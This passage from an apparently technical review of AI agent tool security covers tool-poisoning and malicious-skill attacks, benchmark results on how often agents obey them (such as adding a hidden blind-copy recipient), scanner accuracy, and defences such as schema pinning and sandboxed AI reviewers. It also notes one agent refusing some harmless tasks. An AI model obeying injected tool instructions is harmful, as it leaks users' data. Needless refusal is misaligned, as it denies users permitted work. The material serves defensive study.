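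| Where the malicious text was | Agent-native models obeyed | General models obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description (50 cases) | 53.3% | 46.0% |
| The same 50 texts in the user's message | about 60% | about 90% |
| Tool output (24 cases) | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| The same 24 texts in the user's message | about 26% | about 43% |

The rates for user messages follow from the differences that Syed and Yasaei report. They conclude that models treat tool descriptions as instructions and tool outputs as data. Nine of the ten models showed this pattern, all except Gemma 3 27B.

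The raw gap between 53.3 and 6.7 per cent overstates the effect. The description cases and the output cases are different sets, although Syed and Yasaei describe the payload as the same in both places, and the output texts were much less persuasive even when they came from the user. A fairer comparison is with the same texts in the user's message. Agent-native models obeyed text in a description about 88 per cent as often as the same text from the user, and text in an output about 26 per cent as often. For general models, the figures are about 51 and 38 per cent. The conclusion therefore holds strongly for agent-native models and only weakly for general ones.

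In the description attacks, the model read the poisoned tool's description and then misused a legitimate tool. It never ran the poisoned tool, so that tool produced no output for a guard to inspect. Syed and Yasaei also tried presenting the poisoned description as a catalogue entry for a tool the model could not call, and the attack still worked in about a quarter of cases. Declining to call a suspicious tool is therefore not enough if its description is already in the model's context.

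The success rates may not carry over to real use. The researchers simulated the servers, tested single exchanges and chose blatantly harmful goals. On 379 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark built from real MCP tools, the same ten models followed the malicious instructions between 1.8 and 20.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16 to 73 per cent on the new description cases. The study did not include closed commercial models, which may behave differently.

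### Whether agents notice malicious skills as they work

A skill's instructions take effect through the agent's own actions, so an alert agent could in principle guard against harm at every step. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing et al., 2026) tests whether agents do this. It has 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. Ten of the 91 use popular unsafe or malicious skills from ClawHub. For the other 81, the researchers added a harmful step to a widely used harmless skill. The user's request is always ordinary, such as editing a document or transcribing a recording.

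Each agent worked in a sandbox with fake credentials and fake destinations. For every malicious task, Zhuang and colleagues decided beforehand what evidence would show that an attack had succeeded. They then judged each run on its full record, starting with files, commands and network activity. They used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to judge the cases that needed interpretation, and required it to cite evidence from the record.

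They ran eight models with a minimal set of tools ("plain" in the table) and six of them also inside a full agent program. The table shows selected results as numbers of tasks out of 91.

| Model and setting | Followed the attack | Blocked it | Missed it, or left no evidence | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, plain | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| GLM 5.1, plain | 73 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, plain | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
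| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku, plain | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku in Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |

An agent may follow few attacks because it rarely reaches the harmful step. In the plain setting, GPT-5.4-mini followed 43 attacks and blocked none. In the other 48 tasks, it either never reached the harmful step or left no record of harm or defence. Inside Codex CLI, it got further through the skills' instructions and followed 64 attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to block more than ten attacks in any setting. In the plain setting, it also refused five of the 50 harmless tasks, while no other combination of model and setting refused any.

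The agents often finished the visible task and treated the harmful step as a normal part of the work. They did comparatively well when the attack looked like an injected instruction or hidden text, and worst when it looked like routine setup, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a service. An output guard also searches for suspicious text, so it would probably catch and miss many of the same attacks as an alert agent.

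One task resembles postmark-mcp. The user asks for a status email to one address, and a template in the skill adds a second recipient as a blind copy. Some agents included the extra address, while others used only the address the user gave. The agents could refuse because the extra address was in a file they had read and would have appeared in the message they wrote. In postmark-mcp, the address was in the server's code, where no agent would see it.

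Zhuang and colleagues also ran scanners on the skill packages before any agent used them. VirusTotal flagged none of the 91 malicious packages. The best of the earlier skill scanners flagged 50, and a language model with the researchers' own instructions flagged 80, along with two of the 50 harmless packages. The same team wrote the model's instructions and designed the attacks, so the model's detection rate may be lower on other people's skills.

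The benchmark spreads its attacks evenly over 16 kinds of harm, but a few kinds dominate on ClawHub. Kimi K2.6 followed 75 of the attacks, or 82 per cent, but the success rate of real malicious skills could differ. The results are also hard to attribute to the model alone. In one variation, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code the standing notes of a developer who disliked security checks. With the notes, it blocked 52 attacks instead of 56, but it also followed fewer, 31 instead of 33. These changes are small and the runs were not repeated, so they are weak evidence that the notes made the agent less safe.

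### What to decide before the call, and what to watch during it

Some decisions are useless if made after the tool starts, so the user or the agent's developer has to decide beforehand whether the tool's description may enter the model's context, whether this version may run, which files, accounts and network addresses it can reach, and what goes into its input, x. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a second filter, the Minimizer, which removes data the task does not need before the agent sends it to the tool. Used alone on AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 57.7 to 18.2 per cent, but task completion without an attack fell from 83 to 70 per cent. It would do little against the hidden recipient, because an email tool needs the whole message to do its job.

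A person can also approve each sensitive call. In OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, the agent's run pauses before the tool executes and resumes only after someone approves or rejects the action. The guide advises developers to check the exact target and arguments, and to refuse the action if the review times out. Unlike an output check, this review happens before the tool runs, but the reviewer sees only what the agent proposes to send. For example, someone approving a price quote sees the customer's address and the right text, but not the second address that a malicious tool will add after the approval.

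Detecting that address requires a record of the trace τ. A network log would show only a connection to the mail service, which an honest tool also makes, so the defender needs a log that lists each message's recipients. But the NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no audit log or record only minimal operational data.

Reading a trace the next day, like checking the tool's output, comes too late to prevent the first theft. A control that prevents it has to act while the tool is running, for example by holding any message whose recipients differ from those in x. Users can add such a control to a local server or to their own mail account. If a remote server sends the mail through its publisher's account, the user can't add one and has no trace to read. Any estimate of that tool's trustworthiness then has to rest on evidence from outside the call, starting with what a reviewer can learn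 before approving the tool.

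## Vetting a tool before it is admitted

A registry, a company or an individual user can vet a tool before an agent may use it. The reviewer identifies the tool's publisher, confirms that the program that will run comes from the source code under review, scans that code, compares it with the tool's description, and sets a starting score. Each new version needs its own checks.

### Publisher and source

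The reviewer first checks whether the organisation suggested by the tool's name published it. In the postmark-mcp case, one message to ActiveCampaign would have shown that it had not put its server on npm. A company considering the tool would then have known that it was about to send its email through a stranger's code, though this would not have proved malice, because many honest developers publish tools for services they don't own.

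Docker (2025), which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, shows users the result of such a check in its MCP Catalog. An icon beside each server indicates whether it comes from a known publisher or the community, and Docker reviews the code in both cases. Docker doesn't report how often servers in either group are malicious, so a scorer cannot yet convert the icon into a likelihood ratio. The icon is still useful after an incident, because someone can contact a known publisher.

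### From the source to the running code

A reviewer can read the right repository and still miss the attack, because the program that runs may come from somewhere else. ActiveCampaign's code on GitHub was a harmless email server, but the npm package added a hidden recipient. For V.A.P.E., the cryptocurrency server in the official registry, the malicious material was in the linked repository, and the package was clean.

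Docker closes this gap by building local servers itself from a fixed commit, a recorded state of a repository. The commit's identifier is a cryptographic hash, a string computed from the content, so any change to the code produces a different identifier. By contrast, "latest" refers to whatever the publisher uploaded most recently, and a publisher can move a version tag to other code. Docker's automated checks reject any entry without a valid commit. Docker then writes the identifier into the finished image, the package users download, and signs the image. Users can verify the signature and see which commit Docker used.

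Someone who has reviewed that commit can therefore apply the findings to the image. The signature shows only where the image came from, since any malicious line in the commit ends up in the signed image too. The commit pins a dependency only if the repository lists the dependency's exact hash and the build process follows that list, and the launcher in Corelight's study did not follow it.

### What scanners catch, and what they flag by mistake

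Hu and colleagues tested six scanners and a "combined scanner" that flags a tool if any of the six does. VirusTotal checks a file with many antivirus engines, while Bandit and Semgrep search source code for insecure or suspicious patterns. The other three, from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup, are for AI tools and use both fixed rules and a language model.

They used three collections of tools. The first had 1,300 standalone malicious tools, each a single harmful function, with 100 for each of the 13 behaviours described earlier. For the second, they added one of these functions to each of 5,727 real tools. The third had 4,846 benign real tools from 1,147 repositories.

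| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools caught | Embedded malicious tools caught | Benign repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 1% | 43% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Bandit | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| Combined | 74% | 92% | 66% |

These averages are calculated from the paper's tables, which break the results down by behaviour and by type of tool. Hu and colleagues counted misses per tool but false alarms per repository, so the units differ between columns. They ran VirusTotal on only a sample of 1,300 embedded tools.

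The combined scanner flagged about 753 of the 1,147 benign repositories, and Bandit alone accounted for about 720 of them. Bandit looks for insecure code, which is common in benign tools. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 of 222 open-source MCP repositories. To check whether the benign collection contained undiscovered attacks, two members of Hu's team read 200 of the flagged tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

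The same false alarms explain why the combined scanner detects embedded malicious functions more often than standalone ones, although embedding should make them harder to find. A tool with an embedded malicious function can set off an alarm through that function or through the benign code around it. The combined scanner missed 25.5 per cent of the standalone functions and passed 34.3 per cent of the benign repositories. If these outcomes were independent, it would miss about 9 per cent of tools with embedded malicious functions (0.255 × 0.343) and flag the other 91 per cent, close to the measured 92 per cent. Much of the scanner's apparent success therefore comes from flagging host tools that it would often have flagged without the malicious function.

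Hu and colleagues also suggest that malicious code can look stranger inside a real tool than on its own. Results from Cisco's scanner support this. It caught 1 per cent of standalone functions that secretly save a tool's inputs to a local file, but about 90 per cent of those embedded in real tools. The scanner rarely flags benign code, so false alarms cannot explain the difference.

Real attackers may be harder to catch, because the 5,727 embedded tools reuse the same 1,300 functions, always placed where they run on every call, and Hu and colleagues did not tune them to get past the scanners.

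### What a flag is worth when few tools are malicious

Bayes' rule, which the previous section applied to a tool's output, also applies to a scan, with one likelihood ratio for a flag and another for a pass:

LR(flag) = share of malicious tools flagged / share of honest tools flagged

LR(pass) = share of malicious tools passed / share of honest tools passed

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tools (1 per cent) are malicious and the other 9,900 are benign. The table uses the catch rates for embedded tools and treats the false-alarm rate per repository as if it were a rate per tool.

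| | Combined scanner | Cisco MCP Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tools flagged | 92 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Honest tools flagged | about 6,500 of 9,900 | about 60 of 9,900 |
| LR of a flag | 1.4 | 61 |
| Chance that a flagged tool is malicious | 1.4% | 38% |
| LR of a pass | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chance that a passed tool is malicious | 0.22% | 0.64% |

A flag from the combined scanner is very weak evidence that a tool is malicious. Reviewers would have to inspect about 6,600 flagged tools to find 92 malicious ones. With Cisco's scanner, they would inspect about 97 and find 37, but miss the other 63. A pass from the combined scanner is more informative, because it cuts the chance that a tool is malicious to less than a quarter of what it was. For Tencent's and AntGroup's scanners, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1.0, so it is almost no evidence of embedded malice.

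Liu and colleagues found the same problem with real skills. Their best comparison method that only read the files had a precision of at most 1.1 per cent, so about 99 of every 100 skills it flagged were not confirmed attacks.

The 38 per cent figure for Cisco is uncertain because it depends on only seven false alarms. The 95 per cent interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.25 to 1.25 per cent, which puts the chance that a flagged tool is malicious between 23 and 60 per cent. The mismatch in units adds to the uncertainty. If repositories with many tools set off more alarms, the false-alarm rate per tool is higher than the rate per repository, and a flagged tool is less likely to be malicious than the table suggests.

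A reviewer who relied on overall accuracy would choose the wrong scanner. Hu and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.4 per cent for the combined scanner and 44.7 per cent for Cisco's, but about 86 per cent of their test cases were malicious. At 1 per cent prevalence, the same error rates would give the combined scanner an accuracy of about 35 per cent and Cisco's about 99 per cent, which a scanner that never flagged anything would also reach.

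### Scanners for skills

Cisco also makes a scanner for skills, and three research groups have tested it. The likelihood ratios are arithmetic from their results.

| Test | Use of a language model | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | LR of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MalSkillBench* | No | 35.6% | 9.6% | 3.7 |
| *MalSkillBench* | Yes | 92.7% | 36.6% | 2.5 |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) | No | 91% | 55% | 1.7 |
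| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Yes | 85% | 67% | 1.3 |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) | Local behavioural setting | 2.5% | 1.1% | 2.3 |

The catch rate ranges from 2.5 to 92.7 per cent, depending on the settings and the test skills, but the likelihood ratio never exceeds 3.7. If 1 per cent of skills are malicious, the best of these flags would raise the chance that a flagged skill is malicious to about 3.6 per cent.

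A scanner can perform much better in its developers' tests than in independent ones. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduced a scanner called SkillFortify, which caught 250 of 270 malicious skills in its developers' test and flagged none of 270 benign ones. On skills from sources set aside for testing, *MaliciousSkillBench* found that it caught 25.3 per cent of the malicious skills and flagged 49.9 per cent of the benign ones. A flag in that second test was therefore mild evidence that a skill was benign, with a likelihood ratio of 0.51. SkillFortify's developers had generated the benign skills for their own test, and they acknowledged that real ones, which routinely run programs and use the network, would be harder to tell apart from malicious ones.

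A likelihood ratio also depends on which attacks are common. In *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal flagged four of 4,000 benign skills. It caught 87.9 per cent of the 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, but only 21.6 per cent of the malicious skills in the full benchmark, which covers many more kinds of attack. Most of the malicious ClawHub skills delivered malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3 per cent of those but only 9.1 per cent of the ones that stole credentials. A scorer who took VirusTotal's ratio from ClawHub would give a pass far too much weight if attackers switched to stealing credentials.

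Combining scanners still involves a trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. *MalSkillBench* reports that some pairs catch every attack when a flag from either scanner is enough, but those pairs also flag nearly every benign skill. When a strong skill scanner and two others all had to flag a skill, the false alarm rate fell to between 1.2 and 1.6 per cent, and the catch rate fell to about 36 per cent. Passing this stricter rule is weak evidence that a skill is safe, but a flag has a likelihood ratio of roughly 22 to 30 and would justify holding the skill for inspection.

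In *MalSkillBench*, the full version of Sentry's scanner was the best at clearing skills. It missed 64 of 3,944 malicious skills and passed about 77 per cent of the benign ones, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of about 0.02. A registry could therefore use a sensitive scanner to clear most skills and a strict one to stop a few, leaving the rest for further checks. In practice, a pass would probably be weaker evidence of safety, because attackers can test their skills against a public scanner before publishing them.

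### Comparing the description with the code

An upload is normal in a backup tool and alarming in a calculator, so a reviewer has to judge the code against what the tool claims to do. Shi and colleagues automated this comparison in June 2026 with a program called DCIChecker. The initials stand for description-code inconsistency, which they define for a tool T as:

DCI(T) = (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

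Φ is the tool's function, and Ψ is the set of its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files, heavy processor use, or data sent to outsiders. The subscript "claim" marks the tool as described to the agent in its definition, and "act" marks what the code does. An email tool that secretly copies its publisher is inconsistent because that copy is in Ψ_act but not in Ψ_claim.

A tool's function has to match its declared function exactly, so a tool that promises more than it does is inconsistent. Its effects only have to stay within the declared set, so publishers could cover a great deal with a vague statement such as "may share data with partner services".

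DCIChecker first collects the code behind each tool, starting at the function the agent calls and following calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests. It then asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two separate questions: whether the tool's definition and code are consistent (the direct question), and whether they are inconsistent (the reverse question). Language models tend to agree with the way a question is framed, so the answers often conflict. If they do, even about the type of mismatch, the model receives both explanations in a third prompt and decides between them, a step called arbitration.

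Shi and colleagues labelled 400 real tools by hand to test the method. In the table, precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Reverse question only | 78.80% | 100.00% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% |

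The direct question missed more than half of the inconsistent tools, and the reverse question caused many false alarms. Arbitration settled 153 of the 400 cases.

The recall of 97.46 per cent overstates DCIChecker's recall on tools in general, because Shi and colleagues sampled 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed, whereas it passes most tools. Five of the 200 passed tools (2.5 per cent) were inconsistent. If that rate held for all 15,123 tools that DCIChecker passed in the full survey, it would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools, and its recall would be roughly 83 per cent. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only five misses.

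DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools as inconsistent, the 9.93 per cent reported earlier. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to compare, the share is 11.2 per cent. Thirty-five per cent of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool.

About 75 per cent of the mismatches were in function, which outdated documentation can cause, so most of these tools may not be malicious. Some mismatches matter whatever the developer intended. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking for approval before placing an order on a cryptocurrency exchange but placed the order without it.

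Undeclared effects are stronger evidence of malice than mismatched functions. They made up about a quarter of the flagged cases, or 2.8 per cent of tools with a description. Liu and colleagues found undocumented behaviour in 115 of their 157 malicious skills, or 73 per cent. Dividing 73 by 2.8 gives a likelihood ratio of about 26, which would raise a 1 per cent chance of malice to about 21 per cent. This is only a rough illustration, because the 73 per cent comes from human review of skills and the 2.8 per cent from a program's analysis of MCP servers. A description that matches a tool's behaviour is weak evidence of honesty, since the ClawHub skills with false prerequisites openly told users to install the harmful program.

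The comparison finds inconsistencies that ordinary scanners miss. Of the 197 inconsistent tools in the hand-labelled set, DCIChecker flagged 192, while Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50 and Bandit flagged 34. However, Shi and colleagues surveyed only servers written in Python. DCIChecker also never runs the code, so it could miss malicious behaviour inside a dependency or in a file that a tool downloads later.

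### Docker's reviewers

Docker combines a fixed source with a review of what the code does. Every night, a program checks the source repositories of the servers in Docker's catalogue for new commits and opens a separate pull request for each server that has changed. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, review the changes and any new local servers, write a report, and assign a risk level. A critical finding blocks the change, a high or medium one produces a warning, and anything lower passes.

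The code under review may contain text aimed at the reviewing agent, such as a comment with instructions to approve everything. Docker therefore treats its own reviewing agents as untrusted. Each runs in a container with a read-only copy of the code and no direct internet access. A separate program outside the container holds the keys for the AI services and forwards the agent's requests. Only two files, the report and a list of labels, can leave the container.

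The isolation prevents an attacker who gains control of a reviewer from stealing the keys or altering the code, but the attacker could still make the reviewer write a favourable report. When Docker announced the process in December 2025, its staff read the reports and made the final decisions. Docker planned to approve most updates automatically after more tuning, which would remove the person most likely to notice a manipulated report.

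Docker cites postmark-mcp as a reason for reviewing behaviour. Reviewing only the changes would have suited that case, because the new version differed by a single line. It would have been less useful against AIR's test skill, whose harmful instructions would have been on a web page outside the repository. At the time of the announcement, the reviewers had found several logic errors that affected security but no malicious code. This result does not provide an error rate, because it would be the same whether the catalogue contained no malicious code or the reviewers had missed it.

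### When the source is closed

A reviewer without the source code can still check the publisher, read the tool's definition and test the tool from outside. If the program runs locally, the reviewer can also run it in a sandbox with fake credentials and record what it does. The reviewer can't do this with a remote server, because the record of what it does stays with the publisher. Hu and colleagues note that methods that read code do not apply to such tools.

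Scanning only a tool's definition appears to do very little to identify malicious tools. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP Scanner offline, using its ten built-in rule sets, on the lists of tools that servers had sent to agents. The scanner flagged 15.9 per cent of the malicious sessions and 16.3 per cent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.98, so a flag barely changed the odds that a session was malicious. The scanner missed malicious instructions in unfamiliar wording and could not detect attacks that changed only the server's code. In Hu and colleagues' test, where Cisco's scanner could read the code, a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 61. The two tests used different attacks and settings, so access to the code may explain only part of the difference.

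The score for a closed remote tool should therefore start close to the base rate for its source, with a wide margin of uncertainty. A clean scan of the tool's definition should not raise the score. The reviewer can ask the publisher for an independent audit, but would also need some assurance that the server runs the audited code.

### The starting score

A tool's starting score depends first on the base rate, which is the share of malicious tools where it came from. The base rate can matter more than the scan. The table applies the ratios from Hu and colleagues' test to three base rates: the 0.16 per cent that Liu and colleagues confirmed in two skill registries, the illustrative 1 per cent, and the 20 per cent that Cisco reported for ClawHub. Two of the rates come from skills and the ratios come from MCP tools, so the results only show how the method works.

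| Base rate | After a flag from the combined scanner | After a flag from Cisco's scanner | After a pass from Cisco's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.23% | 9% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 38% | 0.64% |
| 20% | 26% | 94% | 14% |

On a registry as badly infected as ClawHub, a tool that passes Cisco's scan is still far more likely to be malicious than a randomly chosen tool from a registry where 1 per cent of tools are malicious. If the scorer doesn't know what share of a registry's tools are malicious, the score should reflect that uncertainty. For example, if the share is between 0.16 and 2 per cent, a tool that passes Cisco's scan has a chance of between about 0.1 and 1.3 per cent of being malicious.

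A reviewer can vet tools in stages, with quick checks for every tool and slower ones for the few that remain suspicious. In Liu and colleagues' study, confirmed attacks made up 0.16 per cent of all skills, 3.7 per cent of those that matched a suspicious pattern, and 21 per cent of those that also showed a warning sign in the sandbox. Most of the others in that last group were legitimate tools with security-related functions, such as password managers and programs for testing defences. Only the two human reviewers could tell these apart from the attacks.

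The scorer should not multiply the ratios of several scanners as if the scanners were independent, because many of them flag the same lines of code. For instance, Bandit and the combined scanner share nearly all their false alarms.

The starting score also needs two numbers, because many honest tools don't behave as described. Shi and colleagues' survey suggests that, after correction for missed cases, about 13 per cent of tools with a description don't match it. An unexamined tool might therefore have a 99 per cent chance of not being malicious but only an 87 per cent chance of matching its description. A user deciding whether to hand over a password needs the first number, and an agent choosing a tool for a task needs the second as well. The reviewer records both numbers with the exact commit they apply to, or with the review date if the publisher can change the code without the reviewer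 seeing it.

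## Measuring schema stability

A publisher can change a tool after a reviewer has approved it. Schema stability is how much a tool's definition d stays the same over time, and how safe any changes are. An agent's client can measure it even for a closed remote server, because the server has to send d before the agent can use the tool.

Few clients do so. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol has no cryptographic check on tool definitions and that clients don't alert users when one changes. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight MCP products to see what each does when an approved tool starts to accept more kinds of input. They could not determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do, since both are closed-source and their documentation doesn't cover the case. None of the other six asks the user to approve the tool again. The code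 editor VS Code, for example, ties an approval to an identifier derived from the tool's name, so the approval survives any change that keeps the name.

### Storing and comparing definitions

When the user approves a tool, the client saves a normalised copy of its definition and computes a hash of that copy. The copy contains the name, description, schemas and annotations, with the fields in a fixed order and without formatting. Normalising prevents a false alarm when a server lists the same fields in a different order. The client has to keep the wording of the description exactly as the server sent it, because any edit may affect what the model does.

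The client also records the server's address or, for a local package, its version and hash. If a server offers different tools to users with different permissions, the client needs a separate copy for each account.

On every later connection the client hashes the definitions again and compares the results. It should do the same whenever it fetches the list of tools during a session, since a server can change its descriptions between calls, as Deadbugz did. If the hashes match, the client has nothing more to do. If they differ, it compares the two copies field by field, classifies each difference, and does one of three things:

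- accepts the change
- lowers the tool's score until someone has reviewed the change
- suspends the tool and asks the user for fresh approval

The client should keep a changed tool description out of the model's context until it decides whether to accept the change, because a poisoned description can do harm even if the model never calls the tool.

A stability check has to compare each new schema with the approved copy, not with the last version seen. *MCP-38* warns that a publisher can turn a harmless tool into a malicious one through small steps, none of which would raise an alarm alone. Suppose one release of an email tool starts to accept extra fields that its schema doesn't name, and the next release names one of them "bcc". Checking the second release against the first would show no new capability, because the tool already accepted a field of that name, but checking it against the approved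 copy would show a new way to send hidden copies of emails.

A stricter client can pin the tool, refusing everything except the approved version. Pinning can also fail. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that four major coding agents did not verify that the code they had fetched was the pinned version.

### An email tool gains an optional argument

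Suppose a user has approved send_email, and the publisher then releases a new version.

| | Approved version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Sends an email" | "Sends an email" |
| Required arguments | Recipient, subject, body | Recipient, subject, body |
| Optional arguments | None | bcc, which can be any text |
| Any other field | The tool rejects it | The tool rejects it |

The hashes differ, and the field-by-field comparison shows one new optional argument, bcc. Every call that worked before still works, so software engineers would call the update backward compatible. But the agent can now send hidden copies, and someone who plants instructions in an incoming email could try to make it do so. If the user's company limits the agent to known customers by checking the recipient field, that check doesn't cover bcc addresses.

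Ameur and colleagues separate the two questions that this update raises. Let [S] be the set of all inputs that the approved schema S accepts, and let S′ be the new schema. The update is backward compatible if

[S] ⊆ [S′]

To see whether the update gives the agent more authority, they look only at the arguments whose values decide what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose identity the tool uses or how a command runs. They call these arguments K. They write π_K[S] for all the combinations of values that accepted inputs can give to K. The update adds no authority if

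π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

The approved schema required bcc to be absent, but the new one also allows any text. Because the new schema allows more values, the client suspends the tool and asks the user. A release can also narrow what the schema allows, for example by making an optional subject line required. Old calls without a subject will then fail, so the update is incompatible, but it gives the agent no new authority and the client can accept it without asking.

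If the new argument were "priority" instead of "bcc", SchemaCaps would still ask by default, because it treats every argument as able to carry authority. Publishers choose the names, so a malicious publisher can give a dangerous argument a harmless-sounding one. A company can avoid such questions by keeping its own list of harmless arguments. Ameur and colleagues also tried to recognise dangerous arguments from their names. Measured against their own hand-made labels, a quarter of the arguments this method flagged were harmless, and it missed at least 40 per cent of the dangerous ones.

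Another test used an attack much like this example. A reporting tool gained a way to send copies to other addresses, and a planted message told the agent to forward reports to an outsider. The report went out when the client accepted every update or every compatible update, but not when it pinned the tool's definition or used SchemaCaps. The test replaced the model with a script that always obeyed the planted message, so it shows what each client would allow, but not how often a real model would obey it.

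### Classes of change

Classifying each schema change by what it lets the tool or the agent do is a better measure of stability than counting changes. A simple count would penalize good maintenance. For example, if one email tool's publisher corrected its description 12 times in a year, and another email tool changed only once, when it moved to a new host and gained a bcc field, the second tool would be ranked as more stable.

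| Change | Example in an email tool | Effect on authority | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower input | The subject becomes required | None | Accept |
| Wording | The description explains address formats | None in the schema, but the text can influence the model | Check the new text before the model sees it |
| New tool | The server adds delete_email | None for the tools already approved | Vet the new tool separately |
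| New optional argument | "priority" or "bcc" | Depends on the argument | Accept if the user has listed it as harmless, otherwise ask |
| Changed default | The tool now saves a copy in a shared folder unless told not to | An old call has a new effect | Ask |
| New endpoint host | The server moves to another domain | Someone else may be running it | Suspend the tool, confirm the move with the publisher, and return to the starting score |

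The client should also ask if the publisher drops a tool's read-only label, which is an admission that the tool can now change something.

The table puts the most common changes near the top. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers and found 18 kinds of change. The six most common, in both published packages and remote servers, were edits to tool descriptions, new tools, edits to argument descriptions, new optional arguments, replaced tools, and description edits combined with a new optional argument. Package publishers mostly edited descriptions and added tools, while operators of remote servers tended to adjust arguments. By the latest version, publishers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 per cent. A score that fell with every change would therefore penalise more than half of these tools.

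Wording changes are the hardest to handle. They are the most common change in packages and usually harmless, but Deadbugz used one for its attack. SchemaCaps ignores descriptions, so on its own it would have accepted the Deadbugz update. Scanning the new text adds little, given how badly Cisco's scanner did on definitions alone. If only the wording has changed, a client can keep showing the model the approved text until a reviewer has read the new version. This keeps malicious instructions from reaching the model, and the user doesn't have to answer a question about every corrected typo. But the agent may misuse the tool if the new text explained a real change in how the tool works.

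Honest edits can also hurt performance. *MCPEvol-Bench* estimates from simulated updates that a new tool description lowered the task scores of three leading models by 0.81 points on a ten-point scale. The estimate is rough because the effect of simultaneous changes was divided equally among them.

### How often servers change

The largest count so far comes from the official MCP Registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026, with 72,606 version records going back to September 2025, and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one.

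| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or remote addresses | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 10.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if every identifier stays the same while the meaning or the destination changes. He counts every rewritten description as silent, even a harmless one. About 90 per cent of the servers with silent changes had a rewritten description, so most of the 40.6 per cent may reflect ordinary editing.

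The 370 servers (4.2 per cent) that moved to another host kept their registered names, and MCP did not notify clients that had already installed them. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but argues that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The rate must be higher among servers that have a remote address, because only 35.9 per cent of the version records list one.

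Kraishan adds that, among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. He concludes that a review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. This conclusion seems too strong, because the median leaves out servers that never changed and appears to count time from the publisher's first release rather than from a user's installation. Publishers often correct a new release within hours. A scorer can avoid counting these corrections by measuring stability from the day of approval.

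The registry doesn't store tool definitions, and Kraishan found none in the 72,606 records. His census therefore measures how often a server's registry entry changes, not how often the tool definition d changes. A server could send the agent a different description every day without its registry entry ever changing. The best evidence on changes to definitions comes from the *MCPEvol-Bench* survey and the smaller SchemaCaps sample.

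Remote servers also disappear. *MCPEvol-Bench* tested 1,869 remote servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent, a drop the paper attributes mainly to updates that broke the deployed servers. Going offline is not a sign of dishonesty, but a server that returns after a long absence may have a new owner, so the client should treat it like a server that has moved to a new host.

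### Drift, weaknesses and popularity

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of security problem. Among the 6,699 scanned servers with several versions, the odds of a high-severity finding were 2.96 times as high for servers with silent changes as for those without (95 per cent interval 2.56 to 3.42). If 8 per cent of the servers without silent changes had such a finding, this odds ratio would mean that about 20 per cent of those with silent changes did, or about 2.5 times the percentage.

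These findings are weaknesses that don't prove malice. Most of the high-severity findings concerned servers that accept network connections without authentication, which a careless developer can cause by copying a template. The scanner looked for one clear sign of malice, hidden instructions in tool descriptions, and found it in none of the 14,353 servers, but it would have missed subtler wording. Because the data include no known malicious servers, the census can't show whether malicious servers change more often than benign ones.

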